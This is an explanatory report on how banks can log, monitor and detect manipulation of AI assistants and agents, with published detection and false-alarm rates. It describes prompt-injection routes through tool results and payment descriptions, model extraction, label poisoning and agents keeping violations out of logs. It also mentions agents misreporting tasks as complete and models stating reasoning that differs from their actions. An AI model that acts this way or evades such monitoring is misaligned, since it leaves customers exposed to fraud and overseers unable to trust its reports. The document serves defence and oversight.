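| Live model poisoning | Someone alters the deployed model | Update logs and digital signatures |
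| Sensitive data leakage | Private data reaches someone without permission | Access decisions, scans of replies |
| Cross-context disclosure | One customer's data appears in another's session | Customer identifiers on saved answers |
| Memorisation leakage | Replies reveal training data | Runs of near-identical questions |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model or steals its files | Query patterns, file downloads |
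| Watermark removal | Someone strips the marks that identify AI output | Marks at creation and at delivery |
| Model drift | Behaviour changes over time | Versions of the model, prompt and document index |
| Misinformation | The system gives false or outdated answers | The source and date behind each claim |
| Misuse | Someone uses the system for a forbidden purpose | Refused requests, tool permissions, approvals |

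Zhang and colleagues propose this approach but don't measure how many attacks it would catch. The proposal also leaves out attacks on training data and flaws in ordinary software, so it might not cover the Instagram takeovers, which Meta blamed on a bug in separate code. A bank therefore needs to record what happened to accounts and money as well as how the model behaved.

### Evidence of the main threats to a financial firm

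To trace an injection, the bank needs to know where each piece of retrieved text came from, who wrote it and when it last changed. The bank can also save a hash, a short code computed from the text, which will no longer match if anyone edits the text. If twelve customers' sessions go wrong in a week and all twelve retrieved the same merchant's record, that record is the likely cause, even when a filter found nothing wrong with its wording.

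Tool results usually have a fixed format, so a sentence in a field that should contain only "yes" or "no" is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues also treat commands in a tool's results as strong evidence of an attack, but this works less well in banking, where genuine invoices and payment references contain instructions. They also suggest recording where outside text sits in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end.

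To detect data leakage, the bank should record which customer asked, what the software searched for, which documents it retrieved and whether the customer had permission to see them. The bank should also compare the model's raw reply with the version the customer received. If a scan found a card number but the log shows no redaction, the number may have reached the customer. To test whether sessions stay separate, the bank can plant a unique made-up string in one customer's session and search for it in other customers' replies.

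Signs that someone is trying to copy a model (extraction) include long runs of questions that differ by a word or two, and usage that stays just under the daily limit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to copy a legal adviser model. Copying a scoring model may take far fewer queries. The attack by Magara and colleagues used at most 1,000 answers, so a bank that watched only for huge volumes would miss it.

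A bank can spot runaway costs more easily if it records how many tool calls each message causes. In one of the scheme's examples, an attacker asks for a five-year analysis of every company in a 500-page document. If the document names 300 companies and each year needs one search, that one message causes 1,500 searches.

An attacker can also add random characters to a repeated question so that the system can't reuse a saved answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reuse falls from 40% to 2%. The system would then have to compute 98 answers per 100 questions instead of 60, which is 63% more with no increase in traffic.

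To detect misuse, the bank should keep refused requests so that it can recognise reworded versions. Mooney's *Abusing AI interfaces*, an article promoting the software company Datadog's monitoring products, points out that one toxic prompt may not signal an attack, but a pattern of them is worth monitoring.

The bank should also record how often the assistant takes important actions without the required approval, and how soon staff reverse those actions. Frequent reversals within minutes suggest that the assistant is making mistakes or that someone is exploiting it.

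### A record of one exchange

The table turns this into a record that a bank could keep for each exchange with its assistant.

| Part of the record | Fields to save | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Session and account | Session and account numbers, time, channel, device, identity checks passed and failed | Whether the session connects to other logins, payments or failed attempts |
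| Model and prompt | Model version, system prompt version, settings, available tools | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
| Customer's input | Original message, uploaded files, count of invisible characters | What the customer asked for |
| Retrieved items | Identifier, author, date last changed, hash, position in the prompt | Who wrote the text that influenced the model |
| Guardrail verdicts | Filter version, score, threshold, decision | What the filter missed or nearly caught |
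| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, permission used, result, any approval | What the assistant tried to do and what really changed |
| Reply | Text before and after filtering, links, phone numbers | Whether the customer received something harmful |
| Business outcome | Resulting payment, account change or claim decision, plus any later complaint, reversal or fraud finding | Whether anyone lost money |

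The arguments of a tool call are the details the model passes to the tool, such as the amount and payee of a transfer. Without them, the log would show that the assistant changed a contact address but not the new address. They also make it possible to spot unusual values, such as a call for $100,000 to a payment tool that normally handles amounts below $1,000.

The bank should save guardrail verdicts even when a message passes. At Bunq, the injected payment description got past the guardrails, so a log of only blocked messages would not have included it. Saving the scores also lets the bank check later whether a stricter threshold would have caught an attack, and how many harmless messages it would have blocked.

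The business outcome may take weeks to become clear, so the bank has to be able to add to the record after the chat ends.

Protecting what customers write is much harder than storing it, so storage for text is unlikely to be the main obstacle to recording conversations. A million conversations a month, each with 10,000 tokens of text at roughly four bytes per token, would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

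### A session in which every message looks harmless

Suppose a thief knows a customer's date of birth and postcode and contacts the bank's assistant through the chat for people who can't log in.

| Time | Event | System with the record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Someone opens a chat on a phone new to the account and answers two security questions | Chat | The customer bought a new phone |
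| 14:04 | The assistant replaces the account's email address | Chat and customer records | The customer changed email provider |
| 14:07 | The assistant sends a password reset link to "the email on file" | Chat and login | The customer forgot the password |
| 14:09 | Someone uses the link to set a new password | Login | The customer followed the instructions |
| 14:31 | Someone sends €1,900 to a new payee | Payments | The customer paid a builder |

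The messages contain no hostile instructions, so the guardrails let them all through. The model version is the usual one, and the assistant retrieves only the customer's own details. Even the tool call at 14:07 appears to follow the rule that reset links go only to an address on file.

That address had been on file for three minutes. The bank can see this only if it records which address received the link and when it added that address, because an entry of "email on file" would look the same in an honest session. The identity-check field also shows that the person had answered two questions whose answers are easy to steal and had not confirmed the change from the old email address.

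Other accounts may provide stronger evidence. If three of them had switched to the same new email address that week, a lost password would be a poor explanation. The payment to a new payee adds to the suspicion, but an honest customer with a new phone and a new email address could produce all five rows of the table. The number of such customers a rule would wrongly flag depends on the detector's accuracy.

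### Joining the AI log to fraud, login and payment data

In this example, the team that runs the assistant sees a polite conversation and a completed request. The login team sees a successful reset, and the payments team sees an affordable transfer. Fraud investigators may learn of the fraud only when the real customer complains. No team has made a mistake with its own data, but the full sequence can be seen only by combining the teams' records.

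A shared session number makes this easier. The assistant's software can attach the number to each tool call, and the customer-record and login systems can save it with the changes they make. The payment at 14:31 comes from a new login with a different session number, so the bank has to connect it to the earlier session through the account number and the device.

The systems' clocks must also agree. If the chat system uses British summer time and the login system uses universal time, the reset appears at 13:07, almost an hour before the contact change. An automatic rule that looks for a contact change followed by a reset would miss this sequence.

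The bank also needs to combine the records quickly. The thief took 27 minutes to get from the contact change to the payment, so combining them overnight could help an investigator but couldn't stop the transfer. The bank could immediately send its payment checks a few fields, such as the age of the contact address and the time since the last reset, and leave the full conversation in the chat system.

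When investigators confirm that the €1,900 was stolen, they should also add that finding to the conversation's record. Otherwise the bank may go on counting the conversation as good customer service, and could use it as an example when it trains or tests the next version of the assistant.

### What to record about agents

An agent may read records, choose tools and change its plan many times before it finishes. The Financial Stability Board's June consultation suggests that firms document:

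- the agent's reasoning at each point where it makes a decision on its own
- the data and tools it accesses, including through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data
- the final outcome, including how the agent interprets success
- signs that the agent is using more access than its task requires.

The fourth item may be the most useful for detecting manipulation. Suppose a customer asks an agent to dispute a €40 card payment. The agent needs the details of the payment and the merchant, and perhaps the card's recent history. If it also reads the customer's mortgage file, something may have redirected it, even though its permissions allow all of those searches. To notice this, the bank has to list in advance what each type of task needs, then compare that list with what the agent used.

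Recording how the agent interprets success can reveal when it reports a task as complete too early. For example, an agent might report that it has resolved a dispute when it has only emailed the merchant. The bank should compare the agent's report with the dispute's status in the dispute system.

An agent's tool calls and database changes are better evidence of what happened than its stated reasoning. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an insurer that has to allow for research showing that a language model may describe one set of steps while using another. A written explanation can still give an investigator a lead.

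The consultation also recommends giving each agent its own identifier and keeping an audit trail of its transactions. An identifier is especially useful when several agents share a system, because the log could otherwise list all their actions under one service account. JPMorgan Chase's response to the consultation adds that firms may need to know which person, program or other agent started, approved, configured or supervised an agent. It also lists the agent's use of memory and the conditions that triggered an action.

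Such records grow quickly. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the draft's warning that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps, and that watching its decisions in real time becomes impractical as use grows. If agents perform 1,000 tasks a day at 300 steps each, staff would have 300,000 steps to read. Software has to select the steps a person should review, for example those where an agent accessed unexpected records.

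The final guidance, published in October, strengthened the recommendations on agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A log should therefore show which trigger applied, who approved the action and what information that person saw. The consultation recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything, and recording how long they spend on each case would help identify them.

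The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", a comparison JPMorgan Chase had criticised. In the final text, the Board warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", which is a good reason for monitoring to record how the agent interpreted its goal.

### What scoring models and identity checks need

For a scoring model, the bank needs to record the value and source of every input, because an income figure that the applicant typed deserves less trust than one from the bank's own payment records. It also needs to record the model version, the score, the decision, any explanation it gave and the threshold in force at the time. Without that threshold, an investigator couldn't tell whether a group of €690 payments were just below the limit or well below it.

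Lenders should keep abandoned forms and quick eligibility checks as well as completed applications. Someone looking for the model's threshold may request twenty quotes and submit only one application, and a lender that saves only the application will have no record of the quotes. Lenders should also record the device identifier, since a fraudster can change the name on each quote.

Poisoning leaves evidence in the training labels, so the lender should record who or what supplied each label, when, and whether anyone later changed it. If one employee account changes many labels from "fraud" to "honest" shortly before retraining, the lender should investigate before it uses the new model.

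For each identity check, monitoring should record the document, face-match and liveness results separately, along with the number of attempts. A single "passed" entry could hide three failed liveness checks and a document score just above the minimum. Monitoring should also record the camera's name, signs of virtual-camera software and any switch between the app and the website, because an injected video may leave no trace in the picture.

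It is harder to decide whether to keep the images. Banks have needed them to find forged documents when re-examining old account-opening files. But a store of passport and face images is a valuable target, and customers can't replace their faces after a theft. A bank could encrypt the images, restrict access to investigators and delete them sooner than the results of the checks.

### Personal data and retention

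Monitoring can cause the kind of leak it is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system saves the customer's full card number and security code in readable form. Employees or suppliers with access to the logs could see them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before storage. Even a high share can leave many fields exposed. If a bank logs a million sensitive fields a month and masks 99.5% of them, 5,000 remain readable. The measure also covers only fields that the bank has labelled as sensitive, so it could miss a card number that a customer typed within a sentence.

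Masking can also destroy evidence. If the bank had blanked out the new email address in the worked example, it couldn't have found the same address on three other accounts. As a compromise, the software can save only a keyed hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the address and a secret key. Identical addresses produce identical fingerprints, so the bank can match them without displaying the address. If the hash had no key, a thief could hash every possible phone number, or a long list of email addresses, until one matched.

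Software that tidies text can cause a similar loss. Some of it strips out invisible characters before saving a message. These characters are one of the clearest signs of disguised text, so the bank should count them before the software removes them.

Firms should also record who accesses the logs and what they look up. An employee who repeatedly looks up one customer's conversations may be investigating a complaint or collecting details for a fraudster. Requiring a case number for each search would make it easier to tell the difference.

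How long a bank keeps its records affects which attacks it can reconstruct. Meta took about six weeks to discover the Instagram takeovers. A firm that took as long but deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence from the first two weeks. Loans can take months to default, so banks need to keep evidence about scoring models even longer.

Keeping full logs for years would expose customers to more harm if someone stole them, and data protection law may not allow it. A bank can delete full conversations fairly soon and keep a smaller set of fields for longer, such as tool calls, contact changes and hashes. It also needs a way to suspend deletion once an investigation starts. If the bank discovers an attack after deleting the conversations, it may be unable to explain the attack fully, even if it can still identify the affected accounts.

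### Protecting the log from tampering

An attacker who can edit the log can hide the attack. Certavixx Technologies argues in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation that strong controls elsewhere can't make up for the lack of an audit trail that nobody can alter.

A hash chain makes alterations visible. Each record's fingerprint includes the fingerprint of the record before it:

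hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and H the function that computes fingerprints. If someone edits record 50, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the bank should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the attacker can't reach.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events an application sends with those the monitoring system receives. If the assistant's tools ran 10,000 times and the log contains 9,940 calls, the bank should find out what happened to the other 60. The tools should report their own activity so the count doesn't depend on the assistant.

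The assistant should have no permission to edit or delete its logs. Some weaknesses in the FinVault tests let an attacker keep a violation out of the log, which suggests that a manipulated agent could do the same at a firm with poor controls. If the bank uses a language model to review its logs, a hostile instruction saved from an old payment reference could influence that model, so it should have no tools that can change anything.

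### When the vendor has the logs

Many banks rent their models, and some buy a complete chatbot from a vendor. A bank that builds its own assistant around a rented model can record what it sends and receives by passing all traffic through its software. It can't see evidence inside the model, such as changes in internal activity, and may not see the results of the vendor's filters. With a complete chatbot, the bank may receive only the final conversation, without the retrieved records or the tool calls.

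Zhang and colleagues consider rigorous audit logging infeasible when outsiders can see only a closed system's inputs and outputs. They call on cloud providers to supply limited monitoring data without revealing how their models work. Until providers do this, a bank has to negotiate for the data. The Financial Stability Board recommends contracts that give firms rights to access, audit and information, and describes banks that also require notice of changes. A bank should specifically ask for records of tool calls and retrieved items, and agree on how quickly the provider must deliver them after an incident.

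The bank can check for unannounced model changes by asking the model the same test questions every day. A sudden shift in the answers may reveal an update, though small variations are normal. If the vendor provides too little information, the Financial Stability Board suggests extra testing, closer human oversight or limiting the product to low-risk uses. For example, an assistant whose tool calls the bank can't inspect might be acceptable for explaining opening hours but would be a poor choice for changing contact details.

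Common standards would make these negotiations easier, but existing ones cover different parts of the problem. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, defines shared names for fields such as the model and the number of tokens. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and certification requires an outside audit. The Financial Stability Board recommends MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 lists, which catalogue attacks and weaknesses.

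The 14 threat categories used by Zhang and colleagues come from a Singaporean technical reference on the security of language-model applications, which had not yet been published when they wrote in February 2026. A bank will probably need to define its own fields for events such as a change of payee or a reset link sent to an address added three minutes earlier, because general standards like this one have to suit every industry.

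## How well can firms detect manipulation, and at what cost in false alarms?

Complete records won't stop an attack unless the firm identifies the suspicious sessions in time. Detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless cases, so published tests report a detection rate, the share of attacks flagged, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged. A bank can't work out from these rates alone how many of its alerts will be real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks.

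### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a bank's assistant receives one million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless messages.

| | Attacks | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, one day's alerts take about 840 hours, which is more than 100 people's working day. In general,

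share of alerts that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Catching more attacks hardly helps here, since a detector that caught all 100 would raise the share only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% helps far more. The detector then raises about 100 false alarms a day, and roughly half of its alerts are real.

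False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of triggering the detector, a harmless 20-message conversation has an 18% chance of triggering it at least once.

Research tests tend to hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test cases. One detector tested for the paper would score a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would still raise 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. At the bank's base rate of one in 10,000, it would raise about 2,500.

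### Filters that read incoming text

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the firm flags anything above a threshold. Classifiers use little enough computing power that a firm can check every message, retrieved record and tool result before it reaches the assistant.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these classifiers on the text that an agent's tools return. The material came from AgentDojo, from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, and from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. For the two agent tests, Liu ran the correct tool calls without an AI model to produce outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. The table shows seven of the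 classifiers. The last three columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless text in that test.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default settings | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
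| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A bank that chose a classifier by its score on the BIPIA test would buy PIGuard, which missed nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test. PIGuard also gave its highest possible attack score to a banking tool's harmless confirmation, "Password updated." Its developers had trained it on more than 1,100 examples from BIPIA, so that test resembled its training data. The Horizon-Labs classifier was trained on agent-style text that, as far as Liu could establish, shared no attack strings with any of the three tests. A bank should therefore ask a vendor what data the classifier was trained on, and test it on the output of the bank's own tools.

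False alarms can stop a lot of legitimate work. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, and because most tasks need several outputs, it would have interrupted 69% of the tasks.

Long texts can also raise the false alarm rate. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms in Liu's two agent tests, but *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long documents, found that it flagged 95% of clean emails. One possible reason is that software splits long texts into segments and keeps the highest score, so a long email has more chances to set off a false alarm. The older Prompt Guard flagged only 1% of the clean emails but missed 98% of the injected ones.

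Harmless text that resembles an attack is the hardest to classify. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a classifier that performed almost perfectly on ordinary test data but blocked about a third of harmless prompts about security. Another classifier flagged 25% of harmless legal text. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the released filter LLM Guard caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate when the harmless prompts contained attack-like wording. Banks receive a lot of such text. For example, a customer may paste in a phishing message to ask whether it is genuine, and blocking the question would leave the customer less safe.

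Other detectors use the model's internal activity instead of the text, so a bank that rents its model usually can't use them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors on four small, older open models against twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, the best combination caught an average of only 42% of attacks per family.

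Published filters do much worse against attackers who adapt to them, so all these detection rates are best read as upper limits.

### Checks on replies and planted markers

An output check examines the assistant's reply before it is sent. Simple rules can look for card numbers, outside links or requests for a password, and a classifier can look for harmful content. These checks can catch an attack whose input looked harmless. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) checks both the prompt and the reply, and counts an attack as detected if either looks malicious. It flagged 1.6% of harmless cases.

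Llama Guard 4 flagged only 0.1% of the same harmless cases, compared with 30% in the financial scenarios of Yang and colleagues. Results for its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, also varied widely. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that it caught 85% of a prepared set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases, but caught only 54% of AgentDojo's injections at a similar false-positive rate.

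Output checks also miss harm that never appears in the reply. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a detector that compared a model's replies with its usual ones. It caught only 60% of attacks in which the model carried out the injected instruction and left no trace of it in the reply.

A bank can plant markers that should never appear in a reply, such as a random string in the system prompt or a fictitious customer in the database. The made-up strings that test whether customers' sessions stay separate are also planted markers. Ordinary software searches every reply and tool call for the markers. False alarms are rare because honest customers have no reason to receive a marker, although staff may trigger them when testing the system.

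Markers detect only some leaks. A marker in the system prompt exposes a word-for-word leak, but not a summary that omits the marker. Fictitious customer records work mainly against bulk theft, and won't catch a thief who asks only about one particular victim. If a bank adds 1,000 fictitious customers to a million real records, someone who extracts one record at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting a fake, while someone who extracts 1,000 has a 63% chance.

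### Models that judge a whole conversation

A language model can act as a judge, reading the full transcript and deciding whether it looks like an attack. This suits attacks that build up gradually, because the judge sees the earlier turns. But the results depend heavily on how the firm words its instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions. The false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9% between those two extremes, so much of the gain came from flagging more content overall.

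Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, designed a system called FinSec specifically for financial dialogues. It works in four steps:

1. Software searches the conversation for six suspicious patterns based on anti-money-laundering practice, such as splitting a large payment into small ones. It considers keywords, similar meanings and whether the elements appear in the expected order.
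2. If the risk looks high enough, a language model generates several ways the conversation might continue. The system takes the highest risk on each path and averages the results.
3. A language model reads the whole conversation, together with a few labelled examples, and judges it safe or unsafe.
4. The system combines the scores. The language model's judgement counts for 75%, and the other two steps for 10% to 15% each.

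The second step is meant to catch a request that is harmless now but prepares for a harmful one. For example, a customer who asks about the reporting limit for cash and then about opening a second account hasn't broken any rule, but might next ask to split a deposit between the two accounts.

Jiang and Wu had first tried adding the attacker's viewpoint to a single prompt. Overall performance barely changed, which they attribute to the model becoming too quick to flag attacks. Ordinary banking conversations are full of amounts, accounts and permissions, so an overly sensitive model can easily mistake them for attacks.

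FinSec's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real, was 90.1% on the financial part of R-Judge, a set of labelled records of AI agents at work. It was 94.6% for injection attacks and 85.7% for risks that arise without an attacker. The researchers also report an "attack success rate" of 9.09%, but they calculate it from the attacks FinSec missed, so it doesn't measure how many attacks caused harm.

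The evidence is limited. The 9.09% miss rate matches one miss in 11 attacks, so the test may have included only about a dozen attacks. The baseline's scores for the two kinds of risk are also swapped between the paper's two results tables.

Most importantly for a bank, Jiang and Wu don't report a false-positive rate for FinSec, and an F1 score is no substitute. If half the conversations in a test are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and is right in 90% of its alerts has an F1 score of 0.90, but it also flags 10% of the harmless conversations. At that rate, a bank with a million conversations a day, nearly all harmless, would get about 100,000 false alarms a day.

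### Comparing tool calls with the user's request

Like FinHarness, Meta's AlignmentCheck compares an agent's actions with the user's request. It uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The model receives the request and the agent's actions so far, but not the text that the tools returned, so instructions hidden in that text never reach it.

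Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo sessions with two different models. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. On AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent sessions that includes banking, the Claude version flagged a similar share of attacks (87%) but far more harmless sessions (31%). AgentDrift deliberately includes harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

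Even so, AlignmentCheck transferred between test sets better than detectors trained on examples of tool use. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo.

New tools can also disrupt a trained detector. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A bank that adds a card-dispute tool to its assistant should therefore expect to recheck its detectors before relying on them again.

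These monitors need a reasonably clear request. A monitor can check each action against "pay this invoice", but "sort out my bills" could justify almost any payment.

### Anomaly detection across accounts

An anomaly detector learns the pattern of normal activity and flags large departures from it. It might describe each session by its length, timing, topics and tool calls, then measure how far the session is from others. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the meaning of queries in the same way, and also looking for a document that dominates search results across unrelated sessions. The search check could expose a poisoned help page even if each conversation looks ordinary.

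A detector's false-alarm rate depends heavily on what it treats as normal. The detector in *Grading the Graders* seemed promising on its first test data, but its false-positive rate reached 92% on more varied inputs. Comparing each reply only with earlier replies to the same test question cut the rate to 30%, and the detector still caught all the strong attacks. A bank could similarly compare each customer with others of the same type, since adding 50 payees in one day is normal for a payroll firm but unusual for a pensioner.

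Looking at groups of accounts can also reduce the number of alerts. If 40 new accounts use the same device and ask the same questions, a bank can raise one alert about the group instead of 40 weak ones. But legitimate customers who share a university network or use the same popular AI agent can form similar groups.

### What the measured rates would mean at a bank

The table applies several of the published results to the earlier base rate of one attack in 10,000 cases.

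| Detector | Test material | Source | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms per real alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs classifier | AgentDojo tool outputs | Liu | 82.2% | 1.0% | 120 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo sessions | Abbasi and colleagues | 88.3% | 3.8% | 430 |
| Language-model judge | Indirect injections | *When Benchmarks Lie* | 46.0% | 3.5% | 760 |
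| Llama Guard 3 | AgentDojo injections | *What Can Be Enforced?* | 54% | 10% | 1,900 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo sessions | Abbasi and colleagues | 90.0% | 17.3% | 1,900 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Financial scenarios | Yang and colleagues | 61.1% | 29.9% | 4,900 |

The rows can't be fairly ranked against each other, because the tests used different material and some counted single texts while others counted whole sessions. The Horizon-Labs figure may also understate the classifier's performance, since Liu set a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. At its default setting, the classifier flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

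At such a low base rate of manipulation, a firm could not have human analysts review every alert from any of these detectors. The detectors are more useful as one signal among several.

### How a second signal helps

Suppose the first detector has flagged a message, and the bank checks for a second signal that appears in 50% of attacks and 1% of normal use. It might be a tool call that the customer's question didn't require. If the two signals are independent, the day's alerts divide like this:

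| | Real attacks | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first alerts | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second signal present | 47.5 | 100 | 32% |
| Second signal absent | 47.5 | 9,899 | 0.5% |

When an alert also shows the second signal, the probability that it is an attack rises from about 1% to about 32%, and analysts have about 150 urgent alerts to review instead of 10,000. But half of the detected attacks don't show the second signal, so the bank should use it to prioritize alerts, not to discard those without it.

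The calculation is easier with odds, the ratio of attacks to harmless cases. Each independent signal multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The second signal multiplies them by 50% / 1% = 50, which raises them from about 1 to 105 to about 1 to 2. A third signal that was ten times as common in attacks as in harmless cases would raise the probability that a case is an attack to about 83%.

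Real signals are rarely independent, because one harmless cause often produces several of them. A new phone can explain an unknown device, a changed number and a password reset. The bank needs to know how often the second signal appears among harmless sessions that already show the first, not among all harmless sessions. If that share is 20% instead of 1%, about 2,000 harmless sessions show both signals, and the probability that a session with both is an attack is only 2.3%.

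Two classifiers trained on the same public attacks may both miss the same new attack, so buying a second one may add cost but little protection. Signals from different parts of the business are more likely to add information. For example, a classifier that reads payment descriptions and a rule that checks the age of an email address are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Once investigators have labelled a bank's past alerts, the bank can use them to measure the overlap, and software can learn from the labels. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a system that sorts alarms so that reviewers can find the false ones sooner. When reviewers had time to check only the top 5% of cases, the system found 42% more false alarms than an earlier method. But only about 16% of the alarms (638 of 4,054) were false, so the result may not carry over to a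 bank where 99% of alarms are false.

### Setting thresholds by possible harm

A single threshold for every alert makes little sense, because a wrong answer about opening hours does less damage than a wrong transfer. A bank can compare the cost of an extra check with the loss it would prevent. The check is worthwhile when

p > c / L

where p is the probability of an attack, c the cost of the check, including the customer's inconvenience, and L the loss the check would prevent if the attack were real.

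If an extra confirmation costs €2 in time and trouble, it is worthwhile for a €1,900 transfer when the probability of manipulation is above 0.1%. The first alert raises that probability to 0.9%, which is enough to justify asking. For a €20 transfer the threshold is 10%, and the bank should wait for both signals. Freezing the account might cost an honest customer €100 in missed bills and phone calls, so for the €1,900 transfer a freeze is justified only above 5.3%.

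These figures assume that the check always stops the attack. If it stops only half of attacks, the threshold doubles. The bank should also add up a customer's recent payments, or a thief could make many small transfers that each fall below the threshold. Losses of personal data are harder to price, but the bank can't reverse them, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

A bank also has to set its thresholds on its own traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues used tidy, prepared instructions to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real prompts reduced the false alarms but revealed large gaps in detection. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks the detector catches. For one family of attacks, it caught 11% when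 it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%.

### Testing detectors with staged attacks

A bank can count false alarms by investigating its alerts, but this won't reveal the attacks that raised no alert. To measure how many attacks it misses, the bank can have its own testers send known attacks through the live system from test accounts and check which ones raise an alert. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real financial conditions, so a bank can't rely on published results alone.

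Firms need to test each type of attack separately, since a good average can hide a type that the detector misses entirely. They also need to repeat the tests after every update. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling one attack family to a detector's reference data. On one model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, the same kind of change did not improve detection of the target family and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%.

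Small tests prove less than they seem to. A detector that catches 19 of 20 staged attacks has a measured rate of 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Low false-positive rates need much larger samples. If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless cases, its true rate is probably below

3 / n

with about 95% confidence. The financial test by Yang and colleagues has 107 harmless cases. A perfect score on them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, or about 28,000 false alarms a day in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a bank needs about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. It can use ordinary traffic, but at the assumed base rate 30,000 messages contain about three attacks, so someone should read the flagged ones before counting them as mistakes.

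Testers should also record whether each staged attack changed what the assistant did. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of the sessions in which an attack succeeded but only 21% of those in which it failed. That helps an analyst find real damage, but a bank that also wants early warning of failed attempts needs another detector.

A useful test tracks the alert until it reaches an analyst, because an alert that took an hour to get there would have been too late to stop the 27-minute theft in the earlier example. The bank should label test sessions in its records so that staged attacks don't distort its fraud statistics or enter a model's training data as real ones.

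### What a quiet dashboard means

A dashboard with no alerts can mean that nobody attacked, that the detectors missed the attacks or that the monitoring has broken. The cause is sometimes clear. For example, a detector that normally raises 10,000 false alarms a day and suddenly raises none is almost certainly faulty.

When a detector with few false alarms raises no alerts, its detection rate determines how confident a firm can be that no attack occurred. If three independent attacks occur, a detector that catches 95% of attacks has about a one in 8,000 chance of missing them all, while one that catches 20% has a 51% chance. The chance of missing all three is higher if the attacks are similar, because a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. For example, the injected payment description that got past Bunq's guardrails would have triggered no guardrail alerts, however many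 customers received it.

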